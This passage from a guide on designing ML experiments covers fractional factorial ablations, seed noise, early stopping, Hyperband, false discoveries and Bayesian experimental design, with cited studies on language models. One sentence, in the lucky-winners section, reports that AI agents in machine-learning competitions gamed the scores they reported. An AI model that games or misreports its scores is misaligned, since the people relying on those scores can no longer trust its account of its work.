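Multiplying columns together reveals all the aliases. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of pluses, written I, so multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives I = ABCD. Multiplying that by AB gives AB = CD.

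| What the eight runs can estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| A + BCD | 1.5 |
| B + ACD | 1.5 |
| C + ABD | 2.0 |
| D + ABC | 1.0 |
| AB + CD | −1.5 |
| AC + BD | 0 |
| AD + BC | 0 |

The eighth quantity is the average score, whose alias is ABCD.

The invented scores contain the overlap from the earlier example. A and B together add 3 points, C adds 2 and D adds 1. With leave-one-out, the team would have dropped both A and B and been left with the model in run 5, which scores 3 points less than the full model. The factorial runs show that all four components help on average and that A and B overlap.

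The first eight runs don't show which two overlap. If A and B overlap, the team can drop either one without lowering the score. If C and D overlap instead, D lowers the score by half a point whenever C is present, so the team should drop D. A ninth run, with A, B and C but not D, would score 65 in the first case and 66.5 in the second. The team could then tell which pair overlaps, unless scores vary by a point or so from seed to seed.

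The team could also run the other eight combinations to complete the full factorial. Box and Hunter do this in an example with four variables. Their first eight runs give −1.6 for the sum of two interactions, and the other eight give 0.8 for the difference between them, so the two interactions are −0.4 and −1.2.

### Resolution and screening

Box and Hunter grade these designs by resolution, a Roman numeral that shows how badly the effects overlap. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are clear of two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are aliased with one another. At resolution V, two-way interactions are aliased only with interactions among three or more components. The numeral is the length of the shortest combination that equals I, so the design with I = ABCD has resolution IV.

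| Components | Runs | GPU-hours | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1,080 | IV |
| 5 | 16 | 2,160 | V |
| 7 | 8 | 1,080 | III |
| 7 | 16 | 2,160 | IV |
| 11 | 12 | 1,620 | III |
| 15 | 16 | 2,160 | III |

The team can fit seven components into eight runs by assigning each interaction column to a new component, starting with D = AB. But the estimate for D then includes the overlap between A and B. If D adds 1.5 points, the overlap of −1.5 cancels it, and D appears to have no effect. Repeating the eight runs with every sign reversed separates all the main effects from the two-way interactions, giving a 16-run, resolution IV design for the seven components.

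Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published the 12-run design in 1946 as part of a family whose run counts are multiples of four rather than powers of two. *Plackett-Burman Designs*, in the manual for the pyDOE software package, recommends these designs for screening, where only main effects are of interest. JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs* gives an example with ten components, where the experimenters used 12 runs because they were unwilling to pay for the 16 that a standard fraction needs. Each main effect estimate in such a design picks up a small part of many two-way interactions. In the 12-run version that part is a third, so an overlap of 1.5 points between A and B would shift every other component's estimate by half a point, up or down.

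Screening works best when most of the components have no effect. If any one of the four components in the eight-run table has no effect, the same eight runs are a full factorial for the other three. Box and Hunter mention a 32-run design that contains a full factorial for any three of sixteen variables.

### How many runs the factorial design saves

Let σ² be the variance in score between runs that differ only in their seed. In the eight-run design, each main effect is the difference between two averages of four runs, so its variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. In leave-one-out with one run per model, each effect is the difference between two single runs, so its variance is 2σ². Training each of the five models four times would reduce this to σ²/2, but would take 20 runs and 2,700 GPU-hours, compared with 1,080 GPU-hours for the eight-run design. Training the full model six times and the other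 four models three times each would give the same variance with 18 runs.

Medical researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a trial that tested seven components of a therapy for depression in a single experiment instead of seven separate ones. The trial required a sample of 632 people.

However, the saving depends on what the team wants to know. A main effect averages over runs with and without the other components. If the team wants to know what removing A would do to the full model, it must add the estimates for A, AB, AC and AD. Each has variance σ²/2, so the sum has variance 2σ², the same as leave-one-out with one run per model. The factorial design is more precise only to the extent that the team can ignore interactions. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables*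 (2009) therefore tells researchers to consider whether their question is about a main effect or a simple effect, which is the effect of one component while the others stay fixed.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that errors in different runs are independent and have the same variance, and the fractional designs also assume that high-order interactions are small. Box and Hunter thought small interactions were likely when a result varies smoothly with the settings or when the alternatives resemble each other, but even then they advised treating the assumption as tentative and checking it as results came in. Assuming that high-order interactions are small is riskier in deep learning.

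If the ablated models all run at the full model's learning rate, every component looks more valuable than it would after retuning. Trying five learning rates for each of the eight combinations would take 40 runs, or 5,400 GPU-hours, which is more than the team gets in a week. Treating the learning rate as a fifth component with a low and a high setting takes less compute. The resolution V design then needs 16 runs and shows which components affect which of the two rates works better.

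A run that diverges distorts more estimates in a factorial design than in leave-one-out, because every estimate uses every score. Suppose run 6 had diverged and scored 20 instead of 65. Each effect would move by 45/4, or about 11 points, so A would appear to lower the score by nearly 10 points and B to raise it by nearly 13. In leave-one-out, a failed removal run spoils only one comparison. The team should record the divergence as a finding, then either repeat the run or leave it out and accept that seven runs can't estimate eight quantities.

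Some combinations are also impossible. A model can't train with two optimizers at once, and a rule for balancing the load among experts doesn't apply to a model without experts. Software can then pick the most informative set of runs from the possible ones. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a published plan for experiments on systems that look up documents before answering, uses such software to choose 242 runs out of 30,720 combinations. The runs would estimate 232 quantities, leaving only ten runs' worth of information for measuring noise. *TCARD* (2026) covers cases where only a few components can be on at once. Its example tests 15 instructions that might improve a prompt, three at a time, in 21 runs.

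### Factorial studies of language models and agents

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five popular changes to language models with a resolution V design, which covered 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Each combination was run with two seeds, making 32 runs. The models used about 51.5 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens. By the six-operations rule, all the runs together used about a fortieth as much arithmetic as one of the team's one-billion-parameter runs.

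| Component | Average effect on loss (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | −0.0983 |
| Muon, a newer optimizer | −0.0506 |
| Replacing most attention layers with a layer that has a fixed-size memory | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalization | −0.0194 |
| A gate on the output of attention | +0.0018 |

The margin of error for each effect is about 0.0043. Part of the gain from experts may come from size, since the models that use them have about three times as many total parameters.

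The gate shows why a component needs testing in combination with others. Added alone to the baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as extra normalization did on average. Across the 16 combinations, its average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Sengupta made other layers narrower to keep the model the same size, so the gate could lower the loss only if it helped more than the narrowing hurt.

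Most, but not all, of the gains were additive. The interaction between Muon and the memory layers was +0.0122, so the memory layers lowered the loss by about 0.049 without Muon but only 0.024 with it. A team that had tested the two separately would have expected adding the memory layers to a Muon recipe to help twice as much as it did.

That reading assumes that three-way interactions are small, and Sengupta's results cast doubt on this. If there were no interactions beyond two-way ones, the main effects and two-way interactions from the first seed would imply that adding the gate to the baseline changes the loss by less than 0.001, but the measured change was −0.019. The gap is nearly four times what noise between runs would typically produce, so some interactions among three or more components probably matter. However, the gap depends on a single baseline run, and Sengupta didn't retune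 the learning rate for each architecture, which could also create interactions.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used the eight-run design with D = ABC to test which of four aids help an AI agent write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground. The aids were a search tool for the documentation, a cheat sheet, a file checker the agent could call, and a rule that kept the agent from finishing until its files passed the same check. Ho and colleagues rejected one-at-a-time tests because these can't reveal when two aids help only in combination.

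The search tool lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three aids changed it by 0.011 or less. With three runs per combination, the spread in results implies a standard error of about 0.009 for each effect, so only the harm from the search tool is clear. The standard deviation also varied between combinations, from 0.004 to 0.045. On a harder set of tasks, where the aids helped more, Ho and colleagues ran only three of the eight combinations, which is too few to estimate the main effects.

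### Can language models plan ablations?

An AI system that ran its own ablations would first have to decide what to remove. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests this in two ways. The first test uses 83 machine-learning papers with 230 ablations. A model reads each paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which automated judges compare with those the authors ran. The second uses 350 conference submissions. The model reads each complete submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with those the reviewers asked for.

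The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 52% of the authors' ablations and 37% of the reviewers'. Ten PhD students also tried the first test, each on one paper. They were much more selective than GPT-5.4 and had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with its 0.43. F1 rises when a plan includes more of the real ablations and falls when it proposes others. But each student picked a paper from a list of 15, so they may have chosen topics they knew, and stronger models have come out since.

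Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement for it. The modifications they suggested were often hyperparameter changes, which reveal little about why a method works.

Scoring proposed ablations against those in the papers can miss valuable ones that the papers didn't include. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the papers and only seven of the others were valuable. A more serious limitation is that the score depends on which parts of a method a plan would change, not on how many runs the plan takes or whether they could separate overlapping components. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a model can design an efficient study.

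*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task by telling the model which component to ablate. Experts graded the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and consistency with the rest of the paper. The best of 18 models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 4.11, while human experts averaged 4.80. The gap was widest in consistency, where the model scored 4.00 and the experts 4.93, because the model's designs sometimes contradicted the setup of the main experiment. An automated grader gave the model and the experts almost identical scores, so a laboratory that used one AI system to approve another's ablation plans could easily miss such errors.

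### Choosing a design

1. Decide what question the ablation should answer. If the team only wants to know whether it can drop one part of a finished recipe, leave-one-out is enough. It should add one run that removes all the seemingly useless components together, which would have exposed the overlap between A and B.
2. Rule out impossible combinations. Treat two alternatives, such as an old and a new optimizer, as the two settings of one component.
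3. Work out how many runs the budget allows, including any retuning, and keep a few in reserve for follow-ups. With n runs, the team can estimate the average score and at most n − 1 effects.
4. For two or three components, run every combination, which takes four or eight runs.
5. For four components, use the half fraction if at most one or two interactions seem likely, and all 16 combinations if several do. For five, use the 16-run design with resolution V.
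6. For six or more, screen them first, on a small model if the effects show up at that size. Then run a full factorial on the two or three components that still raise questions. If the team suspects that two particular components overlap, it should leave the column for their interaction empty, so that the overlap can't distort another component's estimate.
7. If there are too few runs even for screening, remove components in groups, and split up only the groups whose removal changes the score. This can miss a group in which a helpful component and a harmful one cancel out.
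8. When two explanations fit the results, look for a combination where they predict different scores, and run that one next. If the estimates are too close to the noise to tell, repeat the runs with reversed signs before discarding anything.
9. Train the chosen combination and compare it with the full model on new seeds. A fraction leaves out at least half of the possible combinations, so the winner may be one that the team has never trained.

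## Deciding how many repeats to run and when to stop a run

To compare models on new seeds, the team needs to know how much its results vary by chance. That variation determines how many seeds a comparison needs, how soon the team can stop a bad run, and how many of its winning models won by chance.

### Why identical runs differ

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the seed's two effects by varying the starting weights, the text order, or both in a 300-million-parameter model, with five runs for each. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the text order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Either change alone produces most of the noise because training amplifies tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites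 an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different model.

Two runs with the same seed can end differently because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order slightly affects the total. *Verde* (2025) presents a software library that fixes the order, even across different kinds of GPU.

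Evaluation also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate their answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on the two smallest tests. One of those, a math contest, has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer raises the score by more than 3 points.

If a team trains n models and evaluates each one r times, the variance of the average score is

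$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{n\,r}$$

Evaluating a model again usually takes far less compute than training another one, but it reduces only the error from evaluation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the noise from training was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, so a longer test would have left most of the uncertainty.

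### A first batch of identical runs

To measure the noise, the team trains its current recipe several times with different seeds and calculates the standard deviation, σ, of the results. It can reuse these runs as the baseline in later comparisons. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible at once.

A small batch gives only a rough estimate:

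| Identical runs | GPU-hours | 95% range for the true σ, if the measured value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 540 | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| 6 | 810 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,350 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 16 | 2,160 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on σ², so after six runs that number is still uncertain by a factor of about 15. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which measured seed noise in speech models, treats its estimates from six runs as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The team can improve its estimate of σ² without extra runs by pooling the within-recipe variation from every recipe it has repeated.

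The standard deviation can also miss rare failures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss had spiked during training. A sample of four or five runs could easily have missed both. Models with similar accuracy also got different questions right, and agreement between their answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

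### The number of seeds

Suppose the team wants to detect a true difference of δ between two recipes, with n seeds for each. Each recipe's average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level calls the difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the result to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it:

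$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 2\,(2.8)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

*Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rule of thumb for sample size. Under this rule, each recipe needs 16 seeds if the effect is as large as the noise, 4 if it is twice as large, and 64 if it is half as large. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports seed noise of about 5 points. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

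The rule is too optimistic for small n because it assumes the team already knows σ. According to Lehr's table, the true chance of detecting the effect is 78% with 16 seeds and 72% with 6. With 4 seeds it is about 65%, and adding a fifth raises it to 79%.

With 16 seeds for each of two recipes, the team would use 4,320 GPU-hours, most of its week, on one comparison. It often doesn't need that much certainty, because it may only want to choose the better recipe. The table assumes a true difference equal to σ:

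| Seeds per recipe | GPU-hours | Chance that the better recipe has the higher average | Chance of significance at the 5% level, if σ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 76% | 11% |
| 2 | 540 | 84% | 17% |
| 4 | 1,080 | 92% | 29% |
| 8 | 2,160 | 98% | 52% |
| 16 | 4,320 | 99.8% | 81% |

One or two seeds are enough for many early choices, though not for changes that are hard to undo.

Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding seeds, because cutting the noise to a third cuts the number of seeds needed to a ninth. Verma got roughly this reduction by training with 4-bit numbers, which lowered the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. This helps only if the less noisy setup ranks recipes in the same order as the setup the team will use.

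### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Pairing runs by seed takes no extra compute. The team runs both recipes with the same seeds and compares the two runs that share each seed. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n seeds falls from 2σ²/n to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance of each recipe's score across seeds. At ρ = 0.75, four pairs are as informative as 16 unpaired seeds per recipe. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, but in an economic simulator rather than in language models.

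Evidence from language models on whether pairing by seed helps is mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points, while the gain over the same-seed baseline varied by only 0.2. But on a grammar test, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 even with pairing. Pairing probably helps less when the recipes have different architectures, because the same seed then produces different starting weights. With only three pairs, pairing also leaves less information for estimating the noise, so it narrows the confidence interval only if ρ is above roughly 0.55.

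A single run's checkpoints can also show which benchmarks are noisy. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different text orders, each with one billion parameters. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more over a run's last checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for text order). But the checkpoints can't show how lucky the run was, because a model can settle at an unusually good or bad level. For this reason, Verma rejects using checkpoint variation to decide how many seeds to run. A team could measure the variation between seeds and between checkpoints on a small model, then assume that the ratio of the two is the same for the large one.

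Many researchers estimate the noise only at the smallest model size. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) repeated its smallest models with four seeds. The largest standard deviation in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.08, while the differences to be confirmed were 0.40 to 1.05. Noise in the larger models would have to be several times greater to overturn such results. When the differences are smaller, relying on a noise estimate from another scale is risky. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the number of seeds needed changed more than twofold between two amounts of training data, and the loss spikes in *PolyPythias* appeared only at the largest model size.

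Teams with enough compute can repeat runs even at larger model sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly every model up to 3.1 billion parameters, a scale where single runs are common. It found no gain from the constraints, so it reported the largest gain its confidence intervals still allowed. For one version, this was 0.0049 in loss at the smallest training budget and 0.0003 at the largest. A team can drop an idea on that kind of evidence. A single run that shows no improvement is much weaker evidence, because it could be an unlucky run of a good recipe.

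Training logs don't seem to replace repeats. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, used each run's early validation loss to explain part of the variation in final accuracy. This narrowed eight of nine confidence intervals by 2% to 9% when each model had 50 runs, but widened all nine when each had ten.

### Successive halving

The team can also save compute by stopping bad runs early. Suppose it wants the best of 27 hyperparameter settings for its one-billion-parameter model. A full run takes 135 GPU-hours, or 27 units of 5 GPU-hours each. Successive halving gives every setting a short run, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors longer runs, and repeats. Despite the name, it often keeps a third rather than half:

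| Round | Settings | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The four rounds take 108 units, or 540 GPU-hours. Training all 27 settings fully would take 729 units, or 3,645 GPU-hours. If survivors resume from their last checkpoint instead of starting again, the four rounds take 81 units.

This works only if early results predict final ones. Suppose one setting learns quickly and another slowly, with these losses:

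| Units of training | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 3.13 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 27 | 2.98 | 2.87 |

The slow starter is the better setting, but it pulls ahead only after about six units of training. If nine of the other settings resemble the fast starter, successive halving drops the slow starter after the first round. Running more seeds wouldn't prevent this, because the slow starter is worse at that point. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) describes the median stopping rule in Google's Vizier service, which stops a run that falls behind the median of completed runs at the same point in training. This rule has the same weakness. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Khatri and colleagues, small batches led early and finished behind, so either method could have picked the wrong batch size.

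### Hyperband

With a fixed budget, the team can give many settings a short trial or a few settings a long one. The better choice depends on how soon good settings reveal themselves, which the team usually doesn't know. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, proposed dividing the compute among several versions of successive halving, called brackets, that start with trials of different lengths. With a maximum of 27 units per run and a factor of three, there are four:

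| Settings at the start | Units for each at first | Later rounds | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 9 at 3 units, 3 at 9, 1 at 27 | 108 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 at 9 units, 1 at 27 | 99 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 at 27 units | 108 |
| 4 | 27 | None | 108 |

Each bracket draws new settings at random, and Hyperband returns the best result across all brackets. The slow starter would survive in the last two brackets, where every setting trains for at least nine units before the first cut. But those brackets hold only 10 of the 49 settings, so Hyperband protects slow starters only if they are fairly common.

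The protection also takes compute. With the same 423 units, the team could run the most aggressive bracket almost four times and try more than 100 settings. Li and colleagues, using networks that were small by today's standards, found Hyperband over 20 times as fast as random search on three image datasets, but repeating the most aggressive bracket did better still on two of them. A team that knows from experience how early its curves settle should use that knowledge instead of hedging. As *DEHB* (2021) points out, Hyperband also doesn't use past results to choose the next setting, whereas Bayesian optimization does.

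### Forecasting the rest of a learning curve

The slow starter's loss was still falling quickly when successive halving dropped it. Learning-curve extrapolation accounts for this by fitting a formula to each run's losses so far and ranking the runs by predicted final loss. In the example, the gap between each setting's loss and its floor is inversely proportional to the square root of training time. A forecaster who knew this could use the losses at one and three units to predict final losses of 2.87 for the slow starter and 2.98 for the fast one, and would correctly keep the slow starter. Each forecast would be about twice as noisy as a single measurement.

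In practice, nobody knows in advance which formula will fit a run's learning curve. *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) follows a 2015 method by Domhan and colleagues that fits a weighted mixture of several curves. In one run, the fit gave 62% of the weight to an exponential curve and none to a power law. Curves that match over the first tenth of a run can differ widely by the end, so the team should check that its forecasts beat ranking runs by their latest loss.

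Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, take the shape of the curve from a small model instead. They divide each loss by the run's final loss, so every curve ends at 1. Curves from models of different sizes then nearly coincide if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of tokens to parameters, and a third quantity:

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\,\lambda\,D}$$

Here B is the number of tokens per update, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay, and D the total number of tokens. Roughly, τ is the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates.

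To choose among settings for a large model, they train a small model for each setting, matched on the same three quantities, and run the large models partway. If the small model's loss 30% of the way through was 1.2 times its final loss, and the large model's loss at that point is 2.76, the forecast for the large model's final loss is 2.76/1.2 = 2.30. In practice they match a stretch of the curve rather than a single point, which averages out some noise.

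In a test on choosing weight decay, the forecasts picked a setting almost as good as the best after 30% of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% at 3.3 billion. Picking the run with the lowest current loss failed at 1.7 billion. Changing the weight decay changes τ and therefore the shape of the loss curve, so the curves can cross. The method should work for other hyperparameters that act through the same three quantities, but a new architecture might change the curve in ways that a small model doesn't show.

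### More repeats or more ideas

Suppose the team can afford 32 runs and will adopt the idea with the best average. It could test 32 ideas once each or two ideas 16 times each. The right balance depends on how much the ideas' true effects vary compared with the noise. The table gives the average true gain of the chosen idea, in standard deviations of the true effects, if both effects and noise follow bell curves:

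| Ideas | Seeds for each | Effects vary as much as the noise | Half as much | A quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Sixteen seeds per idea is the worst choice in every column. One to four seeds is best, and the exact number within that range matters little. A factorial design avoids part of the trade-off because each run counts toward several comparisons.

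The team can do better by repeating only the runs whose first result is inconclusive. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of AI agents share one best recipe, accepts a new recipe at once if it beats the old score by more than 2σ, rejects it if it does no better than the old score, and otherwise runs it again with a second seed. This rule needs few repeats but accepts many useless changes. If the old score is accurate and the second run only has to beat it, a change with no effect passes 26% of the time. One such change does little harm, but they accumulate because every later recipe builds on them.

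### Lucky winners

The more ideas a team tests, the more false discoveries it makes. If 50 ideas all have no effect and the team runs a two-sided test on each at the 5% level, there is a 72% chance that at least one looks like a significant improvement. If a coding agent proposed 1,000 such ideas, about 25 would look like significant improvements.

The damage depends on how many ideas are good. Suppose the team tests 100 ideas with an 80% chance of detecting each real improvement. If ten of them help, the team will find about eight real improvements and two false ones. If only one helps, most of the team's discoveries will be false. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of ideas, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%. For 50 ideas, this raises the 16 seeds in the formula to 34. A team that can tolerate some false discoveries can instead limit the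 share of discoveries that are false, which takes fewer seeds.

Single-seed results from AI agents' experiments can also be lucky. *Athanor* (2026), a system of agents that improve trained models, evaluated 23 checkpoints with more than one seed. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that its most distinctive claim failed when tested with more seeds. On one skill, scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 depending on the seed.

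Scoring every candidate on the same validation set introduces another kind of luck, which retraining with new seeds doesn't remove. Suppose 1,000 equally good models each have a 50% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 57%, and part of that lead could survive retraining if the model's training recipe happens to suit those questions. Real models share many errors, so the effect should be smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why research agents tend to overfit the validation set only slightly, even though they could in principle tune their models to it.

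The loss from choosing by validation score isn't always small. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents entered machine-learning competitions and chose their final entries this way. Choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap came partly from reuse of the validation set and partly from agents gaming the scores they reported. The team should therefore keep a second set of questions for its finalists and never use it to guide the search.

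### Rules to write down before the run

A team that keeps adding seeds until the result becomes significant raises its false-positive rate. If it checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the rate is about 14% instead of 5%. To keep the rate near 5%, the team can plan the five checks in advance and require a p-value below about 0.016 at each one.

Public contests require repeated runs because entrants could otherwise search for lucky seeds. Someone who trains one recipe with 20 seeds and reports only the best result gains almost two standard deviations without improving the recipe. According to the documentation page *record submissions*, OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest requires a new record to lower the loss by at least 0.005, with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is real. Teams need similar rules for their own experiments, especially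 when AI agents run them, because agents often neglect repeats.

Deciding when to stop a single run needs care too. In Verma's reinforcement-learning runs, scores lagged behind real learning by 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps were almost no evidence that learning had stopped. A steady training reward can also hide a failure. One search agent's reward held at 0.50 while its accuracy on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In ordinary pretraining, comparing the loss curve with a smaller model's can reveal problems early. In a 1.8-billion-parameter run by Bergsma and colleagues, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but this comparison showed that the run had gone wrong at about 60%. The cause was a numerical bug.

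For its optimizer test, the team could write down:

1. The comparison will use loss on held-out text at the final checkpoint, with four paired seeds for each optimizer.
2. The team will switch if the new optimizer's average loss is lower by at least 0.01. It will not add seeds after seeing the results.
3. If a run's loss leaves the reference curve by more than three times the usual variation and stays there for 500 steps, the team will pause the run and look for a bug. If there is a bug, it will fix it and repeat the run with the same seed. If there isn't, the failure counts against the optimizer.
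4. No run will stop for poor performance before 30% of training. After that, a run will stop if its forecast final loss is worse than the best forecast by more than three times the typical forecast error.
5. One in ten of the runs that rule 4 would stop, chosen at random, will continue to the end, so that the team can learn how often the rule drops a slow starter.

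## Letting an algorithm pick the next experiment, as self-driving laboratories do

Stopping rules let a program decide which training runs to end, and self-driving laboratories let one decide which experiments to start. Robots mix and measure a batch of samples, a program fits a statistical model to all the results so far, and an algorithm uses that model to pick the next batch. People first choose the goal, the ingredients and the allowed range of each setting, then mostly keep the robots supplied.

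Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* and found 111 studies, less than ten years after the first self-driving laboratory for materials research appeared. Each experiment uses up reagents and instrument time, so these laboratories have much the same problem as a team with a fixed number of GPU-hours. To pick well, the algorithm needs a way to score experiments that nobody has run yet.

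### Expected information gain

Suppose the team adds eight changes to a stable training recipe, and training now diverges. One of the eight is the cause, and each is equally likely to be. The team can test any group of changes by adding only that group to the old recipe and seeing whether training still diverges.

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) scores such tests by how much they reduce uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Eight equally likely suspects have an entropy of 3 bits, four have 2 bits, and a single one has none. The expected information gain is the average drop in entropy over the results a test might give. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, it is

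$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y,\xi)]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta,\xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right]$$

Here θ is the unknown (which change is at fault), ξ is the design (which changes to test), and y is the result. Bayesian experimental design means choosing the ξ with the highest expected score, and this is the score usually used.

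If the team tests four changes at once, either result leaves four suspects, so the gain is always 1 bit. If it tests one change, training has a 1-in-8 chance of diverging, which would end the search and gain 3 bits. Otherwise seven suspects remain, and the gain is 0.19 bits. The average gain from testing one change is 3/8 + 7/8 × 0.19, or 0.54 bits.

| Changes tested together | Chance that training diverges | Expected gain in bits | Expected gain if the result is right only 90% of the time |
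|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The team always finds the fault in three runs if it halves the set of suspected changes each time, which takes 405 GPU-hours with its one-billion-parameter model. Testing changes one at a time takes 4.4 runs on average and sometimes seven. When results are right only 90% of the time, even the best test gives about half a bit of information, so the search takes at least about twice as many runs.

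Lindley wanted a measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. A test can therefore provide bits of information by his measure and still have no value of information, which depends on whether the result could improve a decision.

### Computing the gain

With eight suspects and two possible results, the gain takes a minute to work out. It's much harder when θ is a set of continuous quantities, such as the constants in a scaling law, and y is a continuous measurement. To score one design, a program simulates many results, each from a different possible value of θ. For each result, it must compute p(y|ξ), the overall probability of that result, which is an average over all possible values of θ.

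The simplest method, nested Monte Carlo, estimates the inner average again for every simulated result. With 10,000 simulated results and 100 draws for each inner average, that takes a million calculations for one design. Making an ordinary average ten times as accurate takes 100 times the computation, but Rainforth and colleagues show that nested Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times. Its estimates are also too high on average.

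Newer methods avoid most of this work. One fits an approximation to p(y|ξ) once and reuses it for every simulated result, so the amounts of computation for the two averages add instead of multiplying. An imperfect approximation of p(y|ξ) gives an upper bound on the true gain, and an imperfect approximation of the updated beliefs about θ gives a lower bound. A program can compute both to see how far off its estimate might be. Another method combines inner averages of different sizes so that their errors cancel on average. If the settings are continuous, a program can also improve the design and the approximation together by taking small steps that raise the lower bound.

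Choosing the most informative next experiment can still be shortsighted. A calibration run may reveal nothing about θ, so an algorithm that looks only one step ahead would never pick it, even if it would make every later measurement more accurate. Deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues helped develop, trains a neural network in advance on simulated sequences of experiments. The network learns to maximize the total information gained over a sequence, then picks each real experiment almost instantly based on the results so far.

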